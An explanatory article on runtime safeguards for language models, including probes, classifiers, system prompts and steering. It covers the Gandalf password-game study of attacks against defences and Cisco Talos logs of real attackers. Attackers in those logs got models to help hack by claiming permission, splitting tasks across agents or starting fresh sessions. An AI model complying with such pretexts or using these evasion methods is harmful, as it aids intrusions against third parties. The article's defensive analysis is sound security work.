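# Can runtime controls on language models assume benign users? What breaks when users probe them

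## What runtime controls are and what they assume about users

A runtime control is any mechanism that steers or filters a language model's behaviour during use, without retraining the model. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, learn to continue text by training on very large amounts of it. Their owners usually want to influence their behaviour after training too. For example, a bank may want its assistant to discuss only banking, and the developer of a model that can find software flaws may want to keep that skill from criminals. Retraining the model for each such requirement would be slow and expensive, whereas an owner can tighten, loosen or switch off a runtime control without changing the model.

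Designers of these controls often assume that users do not choose their words to defeat the controls. This benign-use assumption holds for most people most of the time, but there are public examples of it failing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including Amazon, Meta and OpenAI. Many such attacks are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. How much a jailbreak matters depends on the control, who the user is and how much they gain from a single success.

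### One request, four controls

Suppose a firm runs an assistant for its IT staff. An employee asks why the company's login page keeps locking people out, and attaches a server log.

The firm's software places a system prompt before the question, giving the model plain-language instructions about the assistant's job, tone and limits. The model receives the instructions and question as one stream of text. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data. The model usually follows the system prompt, but nothing enforces compliance.

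As a language model processes text, each layer turns every token (a word or part of one) into a long list of numbers called activations. Activation steering adds a fixed vector, derived from example texts, to these numbers to shift the model's behaviour, for instance towards caution. Someone reading the conversation would see no change in the input. The original documentation for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, listed steering vectors among several hidden ways to make the model less helpful to anyone building a competing model. Willison (2026), a blogger who reproduced the passage, believed this was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this sort. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After loud protest, it dropped the secrecy the next evening and began openly redirecting such requests to a weaker model, according to Understanding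 AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

A linear probe uses the same activations but leaves them alone. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the simplest version: multiply each token's activations by a learned set of weights, average over all the tokens, and compare the score with a threshold. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens with activations $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ and weights $w$,

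$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top} a_j, \qquad \text{flag } x \text{ if } s(x) > \tau .$$

The developer sets the threshold $\tau$. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks or downgrades more harmless ones (false positives). The control is attractive because it adds little cost. The model already computes the activations, whereas having a second model of similar ability monitor every conversation could double the bill.

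A safety classifier is such a second model, usually a smaller one, that checks the text of the prompt, the answer or both. Developers often pair it with a probe. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, a probe screens all traffic for signs of hacking and passes whatever it flags to a trained classifier. The results from both are then combined. If the combined result is against the request, most interfaces send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Chat app users see a notice, while API users get a block and a stated reason unless they have arranged otherwise.

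According to an Anthropic help page, the checks also cover files, search results and stored memory. If the employee with the login problem attaches a log full of an intruder's commands, the log could stop the request even though the employee typed nothing suspicious. One control can also trigger another. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a classifier that triggers extra instructions in the system prompt when it detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware.

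All four controls supplement the refusal behavior that the model learned in training. That behavior is stored in the model's weights, and no external setting removes it. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind add monitors because they judge current training techniques too fragile to rely on alone. The layers help each other. *DoubtProbe* (2026) notes that an attacker's prompt must pass the filter and still convey enough harmful intent to draw a harmful answer. A prompt disguised well enough to pass the filter may be too obscure for the model to interpret.

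### An average and a maximum

Let $f(x)$ equal 1 if a control fails on input $x$ and 0 if it works. Under benign use, the number that matters is

$$R_{\text{benign}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[f(x)],$$

the average failure over $D$, the distribution of things people send. The assumption lies in what $D$ leaves out: it does not depend on the control. Swap one filter for another and people go on sending the same things. A developer can therefore draw a sample, count the failures and expect roughly the same share next month.

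Under adversarial use somebody picks the input because of the control. The relevant number becomes

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \max_{x \in S(B)} f(x),$$

where $S(B)$ contains every phrasing of a forbidden request that the attacker can reach with budget $B$. For any one request the answer is 0 or 1. Either a phrasing that works lies within reach or none does. Averaging over many forbidden requests gives an attack success rate counted by target, and *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), from the older literature on image classifiers, has the same structure: an expectation over examples of the worst error the attacker can cause on each. That worst-case error can never be smaller than the ordinary error, as *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) notes, and the two coincide when the attacker cannot change anything.

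Take a filter that misses 1 in 1,000 phrasings of a forbidden request. Somebody who asks once, in whatever words come to mind, fails 999 times out of 1,000, and a test on a sample of phrasings would report 99.9% detection. Now let somebody try $k$ phrasings blindly. The chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.999^{k},$$

which is 9.5% after 100 tries, passes one half at 693 and reaches 95% at about 3,000. A program can send that many in an afternoon. An adaptive attacker, one who changes the input in response to how the control behaves, will usually need fewer. And a phrasing that has worked once can work again, for anyone who has a copy. Improving the filter to 1 miss in a million pushes the blind guesser's even odds out to some 693,000 tries, which is a real gain against a person paying for each attempt. It is worth very little once a working phrasing is on a forum.

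The two cases differ less in the user's intent than in whether the inputs depend on the model. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams et al., 2018) observes that any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train against. Once the procedure depends on the model, there is no fixed distribution to learn. So a malicious user who pastes in an old jailbreak and ignores the response is statistically closer to the benign case than a well-meaning user who studies each refusal and tries again.

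Researchers do not always separate the two numbers. *GuardNet* (2025) grants its attacker unlimited queries but states its security goal as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall over a set of test examples. That score measures average performance, so a high one is weak evidence of security against a person with unlimited tries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) is more careful. It sets the systems it compares to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, and then compares how well they resist attack. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes matched classifiers that use much more compute on test data, but that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

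Even without an attacker, the average holds only for the $D$ that somebody sampled. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalise badly to long ones. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typos sharply shift the activations at the altered token, which can disrupt probes that read a single position. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found that probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful. A nurse asking about overdoses sends more such prompts than the average user, so the filter will wrongly flag the nurse's prompts much more often than the headline rate suggests.

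### What the attacker wants, knows, sees and can spend

The maximum is defined only once a threat model specifies the set $S(B)$ by stating what an attacker wants, knows and can observe, and what resources they can use. Gilmer and colleagues criticized papers on image classifiers for mostly defending against toy games that matched no real security concern, and asked researchers to give at least one convincing real scenario where their chosen rules would apply.

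Attackers have different goals. NIST lists disrupting a service, corrupting its output, extracting private information, and "misuse enablement", which means getting around the owner's restrictions to obtain harmful output. A jailbreak usually serves the last of these. An attacker who can use any failure, such as a prankster who wants one embarrassing screenshot, has a far easier task than one who needs a specific output, such as a thief who wants working code to attack a particular bank.

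Attackers are usually divided by knowledge into white-box attackers, who have the model's internals, and black-box attackers, who can only send inputs and observe outputs. NIST warns that attacks developed on openly available models sometimes work on closed ones too, so keeping a model's weights private does not fully protect it from attacks developed with white-box access.

Feedback lets attackers adapt. In the threat model of *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, black-box attackers see the model's responses, including refusals, and revise their prompts accordingly. A notice that a filter has fired is as useful to an attacker, who learns which prompt failed, as it is to an honest customer. Anthropic's abandoned plan for invisible steering would have withheld that signal from attackers, but people objected because it would have withheld it from everyone else too.

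An attacker's budget includes queries, time, money and accounts. A memoryless control keeps no record of earlier messages or sessions, so a failed attempt has almost no consequences, and the thousandth try meets the same filter as the first. Account-level enforcement adds consequences. Anthropic's 2025 description of its safeguards includes warnings, account termination and defences against fraudulent new accounts, so an attacker there may run out of accounts while still having attacks left to try.

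### The people in between

Few users fit either formula exactly. Curious testers behave most like attackers, because they base each message on how the control handled the last one. They differ from attackers in what happens after a success. Some testers do it for fun and others for recognition or pay, and companies invite them to try. Anthropic, for example, runs a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5. A control cannot distinguish a tester from an attacker by the text alone.

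Legitimate users may also reword a request after a wrongful refusal. When the Understanding AI journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the request was downgraded to a weaker model. Most people would then try again in other words. Their second message depends on how the control reacted to the first, which breaks the independence that the benign average requires, even though they have done nothing wrong. Security professionals are affected more, because breaking into a client's network under contract involves the same steps as breaking in illegally. Anthropic concedes in its account of the Fable 5 safeguards that only context separates the two: who is doing the work, and with what authorisation. For now, the company aims to block both. It also keeps a "safety margin" of harmless requests that the classifiers block out of caution, and it made that margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier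 models. Anthropic says it started with a very broad classifier for biology because the alternative was to delay the release. That may well have been the right choice, but a wider margin leads more honest users to reword their requests.

A person in distress is not trying to get past the control, and their messages do not depend on it, so formally the benign average applies to them. But such users are rare in most test sets, and a refusal that would delay another user by ten seconds may be the worst thing to send them. Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, an organisation that specialises in online crisis support, on how its models should respond to talk of self-harm. The stated aim was to avoid flat refusals and misread intentions. For these users, a developer needs to count the harm from what the control blocks as well as from what it lets through.

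The determined attacker has a goal worth sustained effort and keeps trying. Pre-release tests are weakest against this kind of user because testers stop when their contract ends. NIST cautions that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could find.

### Why success is hard to define

All of this assumes that we can observe $f(x)$, which was nearly true for image classifiers. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the standard game, in which the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range and wins if the classifier outputs the wrong label. Anyone can check both the size of the change and whether the label is wrong.

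An attack on a language model succeeds when it obtains a "harmful" answer, but there is no formal definition of harmful. Early studies searched the response for set phrases. Later ones mostly ask another language model to judge, which Rando and colleagues say has several problems. Many judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even if it is useless. Attackers can also fool the judge. A defence whose filter resembles the judge can score nearly perfectly while missing the same prompts the judge misses. Human graders do not fully solve these problems, because a non-expert cannot tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

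Text also has no obvious counterpart to the pixel limit. Any text is a legitimate input, and if any input that leads to harmful output counts as an attack, then so does asking the model to repeat a harmful paragraph the user just supplied. Outputs also vary between runs, so a proper comparison involves distributions of responses, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out. In the notation above, $f(x)$ becomes a probability.

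The maximum is also harder to find for text than for images. With images, an attacker can follow the model's gradients, which show how each small change to a pixel affects the error, and automated search found stronger attacks than people did. Text is discrete and the attacker's goal is vague, and Rando and colleagues found that human experts still produced the strongest attacks. A failed search is therefore weak evidence of safety, because it gives only a lower bound on $R_{\text{adv}}$. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to break on average, but argue that worst-case security had barely improved when they wrote.

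Some researchers think the problem is in one way simpler for language models than for image classifiers, because a classifier must get every picture right, while a chatbot only has to avoid ever explaining how to build explosives, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split the forbidden question into harmless-looking parts. That seems correct, and it means a user may get the forbidden information from a series of answers, none of which would count as a failure alone.

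Anthropic has proposed replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a grade, at least for hacking. Its draft scale rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 based on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. In one of the company's examples, a jailbreak leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a real software flaw, in December 2021. It would rate as serious, assuming no other tool could find the flaw at the time. The same jailbreak with the same output would rate zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

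## Gandalf: a public game that separates attackers from ordinary users

Telling whether an attack has worked is much easier when the forbidden output is a single word, because nobody has to judge whether an answer was harmful. The security company Lakera has run a web game on this principle, called Gandalf, since May 2023. A language model has a password in its system prompt, and players try to make the model reveal it. Players type their guess into a separate box, and the right word opens the next, better defended level. The first level has no defence, and *Duelling with Gandalf the gatekeeper* (ITWeb Brainstorm, 2026) reports that the journalist passed it just by asking for the password.

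More than a million people had played Gandalf by early 2025. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) used the game to run a randomised experiment and released the 279,675 prompts they collected. They thought most security tests overlook the fact that attackers learn from failed attempts and that defences get in the way of ordinary users.

### Three parties and one objective

In their model, D-SEC (Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model), a developer builds an application and adds a defence $\mathcal{D}$. Attackers and users then interact with the application in separate sessions. Within a session, a person sends a message, sees the answer or refusal, and can use that response to write the next message. Both groups' behaviour may depend on the defence, so the model can represent an honest user who rewords a request after a refusal.

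Two numbers describe each session: $N$, the number of messages, and $B$, which is 1 if the defence blocked the session and 0 if it did not. An attacker's session counts as blocked only if every attack in it failed. A user's session counts as blocked if the defence stopped even one harmless message. The attacker failure rate and the session completion rate are then

$$\mathrm{AFR}(\mathcal{D}) = P_{\text{attackers}}(B = 1), \qquad \mathrm{SCR}(\mathcal{D}) = P_{\text{users}}(B = 0).$$

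The attacker failure rate lies between the average and the maximum of the previous section, because it averages over people but counts each person's best result across all their tries. The session completion rate is also stricter than a count of messages. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless messages at random, a user who sends 20 of them has a 9.5% chance of being blocked at least once.

The developer chooses the defence that maximises a weighted sum of the two rates:

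$$V^{\lambda}(\mathcal{D}) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AFR}(\mathcal{D}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{SCR}(\mathcal{D}), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the best defence blocks everything, and at $\lambda = 1$ it blocks nothing. Pfister and colleagues allow other measures of security and usefulness in place of these two.

The formula has no term for how common attackers are, so the developer has to account for that when choosing $\lambda$. If 1 session in 1,000 is hostile, setting $\lambda = 0.5$ makes one successful attacker count as much as 999 interrupted users. That may be reasonable for an assistant that can move money, but clearly not for one that suggests recipes.

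### Six defences and two kinds of harmless prompt

The experiment ran from 1 October to 7 November 2024 with about 15,400 players. The game randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4) and one of three tasks: a general chatbot, a summariser, or a chatbot that discusses only wizards. Everyone began with the undefended model, followed by one with a short instruction to protect the password. Players who got past both faced three stronger defences in random order:

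- a word filter, which in the general chatbot blocked any message containing "password" or "secret" and any answer containing the password itself
- a checker, which was a separate call to the same model asking whether the answer gave the password away
- a long system prompt that described forbidden behaviour in detail, with examples

The last level combined all three.

Every Gandalf player is there to attack it, so Pfister and colleagues used 1,000 random prompts from UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, as harmless traffic. They also wrote 60 borderline prompts, which were legitimate requests meant to set off the defences, such as a question about the advantages of an SSH key over a regular password. They ran both sets through every defence in the general chatbot and left out prompts that the model refused even without defences. The results for GPT-4 were as follows.

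| Defence | Attacker sessions that failed | Attempts per successful attacker | Ordinary prompts blocked | Borderline prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 1.4 | – | – |
| Short instruction | 20% | 4.7 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Word filter | 43% | 16.4 | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| Checker | 39% | 13.9 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Long system prompt | 93% | 33.9 | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| All combined | 78% | 86.6 | 1.9% | 26.3% |

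The combination stopped a smaller share of attackers than the long prompt alone, but only players who had already beaten the three separate defences got to try it. Even those who beat the combination needed about 87 attempts on average. The borderline figures are rough, because 3.5% is just two prompts. Pfister and colleagues warn against ranking the types of defence, because they put more work into the long prompt than into the checker.

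A developer who tested the word filter on ordinary chat would expect it to block about 1 message in 30. At an IT help desk, where people often ask about passwords, the rate could be much closer to the 1 in 4 blocked in the borderline set.

### Worse answers without a refusal

The long system prompt blocks almost no messages from ordinary users, but it changes the answers they get, which the table doesn't measure. Pfister and colleagues compared the answers to harmless prompts with and without the defence. GPT-4's median answer was 15% shorter than the undefended one under the long prompt, and 2% shorter under the short instruction. The content also changed. Median cosine similarity, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning (1 is a perfect match), was 0.93 under the long prompt and 0.96 under the short one.

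Pfister and colleagues take this as a sign that the answers got worse. The evidence is indirect, because a shorter answer can be a better one and the comparison used no human ratings. Their appendix gives more convincing evidence of damage, which is that the models sometimes used the password as an ordinary word in unrelated answers. When the password was "impeccable", an answer about a band praised its impeccable musicianship. GPT-4 used the password in 5.0% of its answers to harmless prompts under the long system prompt, up from 1.8% with no defence. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 0.3% to 3.2%, while GPT-3.5's fell. So for two of the three models, detailed instructions to keep a word secret seem to have made the word more likely to appear.

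Users are unlikely to report this kind of harm because they never see the answer they would have received otherwise. The harm may shrink as models improve. When Pfister and colleagues reran the prompts on the later GPT-4o, the long prompt shortened the median answer by 11% and blocked none of the borderline requests. All of these models are now old, and the effect could be much larger or smaller in current ones.

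### Why most blocked messages are harmless

D-SEC measures attackers and users separately, but a deployed filter sees them mixed together, and attackers are usually rare. Take 1,000,000 messages, of which 1 in 1,000 is hostile. A filter catches 95% of the hostile ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It stops 950 attacks and 4,995 harmless messages, so 84% of its blocks fall on legitimate users. In general, if a share $\pi$ of messages is hostile, the filter detects a share $d$ of those, and $f$ is its false-positive rate, then

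$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{blocked}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Better detection hardly helps, because even a filter that caught every attack would still direct 83% of its blocks at harmless messages. Cutting false positives helps much more. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* used to compare its systems, about half of the blocks would be correct. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made the same argument about software that watches for computer break-ins, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor.

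The filter in this example is also better than some real ones. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested two existing filters on a large mix of public datasets. PromptGuard 2 wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts but caught only 48.5% of jailbreaks. LlamaGuard wrongly flagged 3.0% and caught 28.9%.

The filter is still useful. It stops 95% of attacks and interrupts 1 harmless message in 200, which many developers would gladly accept. But a single flag is weak evidence against the sender, and a developer who closed accounts at the first flag would mostly be closing those of innocent people.

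### Narrow tasks, layers and limits on repeated attempts

Pfister and colleagues recommend three ways to get more security for the same loss of usability. The simplest is to narrow what the application does. Players facing GPT-4 beat an average of 1.73 levels against the general chatbot, 1.37 against the wizard chatbot and 1.28 against the summariser. The order was the same for the other two models.

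But the gain was uneven. The wizard chatbot's word filter blocked any message that did not mention wizards, a rule that is easy to satisfy. With GPT-4o-mini, it stopped only 41% of attackers, against 66% for the general chatbot's filter. Narrowing the task also changed which attacks worked. Telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions succeeded about half the time against the summariser and about a fifth of the time against the general chatbot. The experiment cannot measure how a narrow task affects ordinary users, because it ran the harmless prompts only on the general chatbot. Someone who wants a summary loses nothing when a summariser refuses to chat, but many applications have less obvious boundaries.

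Layering means combining defences that fail on different attacks. To test it, Pfister and colleagues took the last prompt from each session against the word filter, the checker and the long prompt. They discarded those that the short instruction already stopped and sent the rest to all three defences. All three blocked the same prompt only 14.5% of the time, so combining them could help a lot. Blocking a prompt when any one defence flagged it stopped 87% of these attacks but let through only 62% of the borderline requests. Blocking only when all three flagged it let through 99% of those requests but stopped just 15% of the attacks.

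The best rule for combining three defences can lie between blocking a message when any of them flags it and blocking only when all three do. Three defences can produce eight patterns of flags, which makes 256 possible rules, few enough to try them all. At $\lambda = 0.75$ the best rule scored 0.85, against 0.68 for blocking on any flag and 0.78 for requiring all three. It let through messages that only the word filter flagged, which makes sense given how many harmless messages that filter blocks.

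These figures probably overstate the benefit of layering, because the players wrote their prompts to beat one defence and never had the chance to adjust them to the other two. Live play still gives some support for layering. In the general chatbot, 24.4% of players beat all three defences separately and only 0.7% beat the combination, though some of the others may have stopped for lack of interest.

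The remaining strategy is to end a session after a set number of flags, so the control is no longer memoryless. Pfister and colleagues tested it on the hardest cases, sessions the player won with a final prompt that none of the three defences caught. Most of these players had set off the defences several times earlier in the session. With the combined defence, a limit of three flags would have ended 75% of these sessions before the winning prompt.

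The base-rate example shows why repeated flags are informative. Suppose 1,000 of a million people are hostile, each person sends two messages, and the filter's errors are independent. The filter flags both messages from about 903 attackers and only 25 other people, so 97% of those flagged twice are attackers. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a related remedy for break-in alarms, using "waiting-time policies" instead of acting on every signal.

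Innocent people do not all face the same risk, however. If each harmless message has a probability $p$ of setting off a flag, and a session has $L$ messages, then the share of users who stay below a limit of $T$ flags is

$$\mathrm{SCR}(\mathcal{D}_T) = \mathbb{E}_L\!\left[\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \binom{L}{k} p^k (1-p)^{L-k}\right].$$

In a ten-message session with the combined defence on GPT-4, a limit of three flags would lock out about 1 in 1,300 users at the ordinary rate of 1.9%, and half of users at the borderline rate of 26.3%. Lakera's *Gandalf the Red* (2025), a blog post with the same title as the paper, suggests that a limit of four has no large effect on usability, but in this example it would lock out a quarter of the borderline users.

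The formula also assumes that flags are independent, but in practice they are not. A security trainer who gets flagged for a question about passwords will probably ask another one. Attackers can also start a new session, which in a later version of the game only required clearing the browser's cache. Session limits therefore probably work best where a new account costs money or requires proof of identity. The 75% figure comes from replaying old sessions, so it doesn't account for what players would have done differently had they known about the limit.

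### How far players resemble attackers

Gandalf's players adapt to the defence, so they represent attackers better than a fixed list of old jailbreaks does. Their task is easier than a real attacker's in some ways, because they get hints about which defence they face, know for certain when a guess is correct and face no penalty for failing. They also need only one word, so a rhyme or a few letters may be enough, whereas someone who wants working attack code needs a long and accurate answer.

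On the other hand, players have little reason to persist. A player who gets bored and leaves counts as a failed attacker, so the 93% failure rate against the long system prompt partly reflects players giving up. A thief with money at stake might have kept going. Some players may not have chosen to play, since Lakera's *Build AI security awareness with Gandalf* markets the game to companies as staff training. The prompt logs that Cisco Talos recovered are more direct evidence of what real attackers do.

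Most attempts by players are also weak. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) collected 194,331 distinct attacks from 947 players of Agent Breaker, a later Gandalf game about AI systems that use tools. Only 5.6% succeeded. The researchers withheld the 210 best attacks from the public release. Those attacks scored 0.56 on average across several models, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the released attacks averaged 0.18. Withholding the best attacks limits misuse, but developers who test a filter on the public set face it with much weaker attacks than the best ones players found.

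A filter can also learn to recognise the game instead of the attack. Fomin trained linear probes on a mix of datasets that included prompts from Mosscap, a closely related password game. The probes classified 99.5% of new Mosscap prompts correctly, but accuracy on those prompts fell to 79.4% when Fomin left Mosscap out of the training data. This matters beyond Lakera because other developers also use prompts from such games. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a safety classifier whose data include successful attacks from Gandalf.

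Lakera also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells runtime defences, so it benefits from a paper that recommends more layers and closer tracking of sessions. Check Point (2025), a larger security company, announced in September 2025 that it would buy Lakera, in a deal that CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* valued at an estimated $300 million. The announcement promoted Gandalf's data as a source of Lakera's strength and advertised detection above 98% with false positives below 0.5%. At exactly those rates, if 1 message in 1,000 were hostile, 84% of blocked messages would still come from legitimate users. The paper tests only simple defences built for the game, so it offers no evidence about Lakera's product. Pfister and colleagues published their code and the prompts, so a sceptical reader can rerun the analysis with a different set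 of harmless users.

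## What attackers typed: prompt logs recovered by Cisco Talos

On 4 August 2026 Cisco Talos, the threat-intelligence group of the networking company Cisco, published an analysis of prompts typed by attackers who, unlike Gandalf players, had no permission to attack. Its researchers had collected prompt logs from the attackers' own computers and found no sophisticated encoding or trickery in them. Biasini (2026) reports in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* that attackers usually just claimed to be allowed to do the work, and the model complied.

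### Where the logs came from

Programs such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, which let a language model write and run code, store prompts on the user's machine. Attackers exposed some of these files online through their own security mistakes, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Biasini calls the collection significant but gives no total for logs, prompts or attackers. The only counts are for individual cases, such as 64 sessions from an operator who wrote in Brazilian Portuguese. Biasini says an unsupported claim was enough "most of the time", but without totals readers can't convert that into a percentage.

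Talos sorted the activity into three groups, again without saying how large each was. Some attackers used models to write malicious software, and some to run fraud and other crimes on a larger scale. Many others were looking for security flaws, often for bug bounties, the rewards companies pay people who report such flaws. Talos often could not tell whether people in this last group had a real client or had invented one to persuade the model. At least one log appeared to come from an honest researcher, so some of the compliance in the logs was the right response. The instructions in that log listed which of a company's machines the bounty programme allowed people to test, and the model helped document more than 40 findings.

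Other cases were much less innocent. A Chinese-speaking operator kept describing the work as a capture-the-flag contest (a legal hacking competition), although the targets seemed to be live services, including surveillance cameras. The Portuguese-speaking operator got the model to help attack login pages after briefly claiming to own the site. One of the resulting programs tried about 1.9 million passwords without success. Yet in another session with the same operator, the model refused to run an exploit against a live website and asked for written authorisation.

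Some attackers also opened a new session partway through a task to escape restrictions, Axios reports. This works against any control that keeps no memory of earlier sessions. A Russian-speaking fraudster instead saved the claim of permission in the assistant's long-term memory, so that it applied to every later session.

### Why a claim of permission works

A model receives the claim as text, in the same stream as the request. It cannot phone the client or look at the contract, and genuine security testers write much the same sentence. How much the sentence $c$ should change the model's estimate depends on how often each kind of user writes it:

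$$\frac{P(\text{hostile} \mid c)}{P(\text{honest} \mid c)} = \frac{P(c \mid \text{hostile})}{P(c \mid \text{honest})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{hostile})}{P(\text{honest})}.$$

Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to test a website's login page, and 100 of them are attackers. If half of each group says they have permission, the claim doesn't help tell attackers from honest testers. Now suppose 90% of the attackers have learned from refusals to make the claim, while half of the honest testers still do. Of the 540 people who make it, 90 are attackers, which is 17% rather than the original 10%. A model that becomes more helpful on hearing the claim is then making a mistake, because the people who make it are more likely to be attackers than those who don't.

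Attackers do learn from refusals. Google describes one who asked its Gemini model to find weaknesses in a compromised system and was refused. The attacker then claimed to be in a capture-the-flag exercise, got useful help, and kept using the same story for several weeks. Google Threat Intelligence Group listed such pretexts among its key findings in November 2025, nine months before Talos published.

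In some of the Talos logs, the model responded with a request for evidence, such as a link to a bounty programme or a written agreement. This is better than accepting the claim, but it helps more when the model can check the evidence. A model with web access can check whether a public programme covers the target, whereas an attacker could have made up a pasted contract. Biasini also found that repeating the words "bug bounty" was sometimes enough to get past the objection.

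### Whom the sample leaves out

The logs come from people careless enough to leave them exposed, so the sample is missing careful attackers, who may well use better techniques. This weakens the finding that elaborate tricks are rare. It hardly affects the finding that a plain claim can work, because a few dozen real examples would be enough to show that.

Even a perfect sample of logs would partly measure how weak the controls were, because an attacker has no reason to prepare an elaborate trick when one sentence will do. Attackers who met a firmer refusal could also switch to another model. A Spanish-speaking operator argued with a model for a long time before switching to an uncensored one, and the resulting attacks took the records of more than 1,300 users from one application.

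Some attackers in the Talos cases did more than claim permission. The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus divided each attack among more than a dozen specialised agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), so that no single request resembled an attack. Talos found little or no sign that the models objected. Dividing the work takes planning but no encoding, and it exploits controls that judge each request separately.

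Other evidence shows attackers trying harder. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) also draws on logs from an attacker's infrastructure, but that operator repeatedly attempted jailbreaks and refined the prompts over time. The clearest example is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. An AI company that wanted to copy Claude's hidden reasoning sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract it. Most failed, and the company then ran a larger campaign using the ones that had worked. An attacker with that much to gain will search systematically, and a test based only on the Talos logs would miss this kind of attacker.

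Reports from model providers have a different bias, since providers can describe only the attackers they caught. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and says they are not typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking, selected for having enough detail to classify. Providers also see only part of what an attacker does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that attackers increasingly seemed to use several companies' models, and the 2026 report of the same title describes an operation that did.

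The two kinds of source disagree somewhat about how much skill matters. Biasini concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with a model. Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk and found that technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. They measured different things, though. Biasini looked at the quality of what attackers built, while the risk score includes how much the model could contribute. Developers should probably not assume that unskilled users are harmless, since one novice-to-intermediate programmer in the Talos logs assembled a list of 9,180 machines to attack and collected data from 54 targets.

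Stronger controls seem to make a difference. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Claude Fable or Mythos, the models with its strictest safeguards against hacking. It also saw employees of the Chinese developer Zhipu give up on extracting Fable's hacking skills and turn instead to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, which they thought had weaker safeguards.

### How common hostile use is

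There is no good public estimate of how much ordinary traffic is hostile, and the share of a filter's blocks that are correct depends on it. In the earlier base-rate example, 66% of the filter's blocks would be correct if 1 message in 100 were hostile, but only 2% if 1 in 10,000 were.

The number of banned accounts does not directly measure hostile use. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, compared with 690,000 in the same months of 2025. Hostile use may not have grown sixteenfold, because the 2026 figure covers breaches of the terms of service and of country restrictions as well as harmful use.

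The number of accounts is also a poor guide to the number of people. In Anthropic's report, one operator producing fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts, while a reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. The 832 accounts studied by Guru and colleagues cannot be used to estimate how common misuse is either, because all were already known to be malicious.

A random sample of conversations would remove the selection problem, but someone would still have to judge each user's intent, which Talos often could not do even with complete logs. The proportion of attackers must also differ greatly between services, since a tool that scans networks will attract more of them than one that plans meals. For now, a developer has to assume a range of proportions and check whether the control is acceptable throughout that range.

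### Checking permission outside the conversation

If the text of a prompt cannot show who is asking, the evidence has to come from somewhere else. *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely*, a blog post by Convective, a consultancy that sells this kind of work, recommends keeping permissions in a separate system that checks them before releasing a sensitive tool. It also recommends limiting what the model can reach, so that an attacker who persuades it gains little. This is sound advice for a firm's internal assistant, because the firm knows its staff and owns the systems involved. It is harder to apply at a company like Anthropic, whose users may want to test a third party's system.

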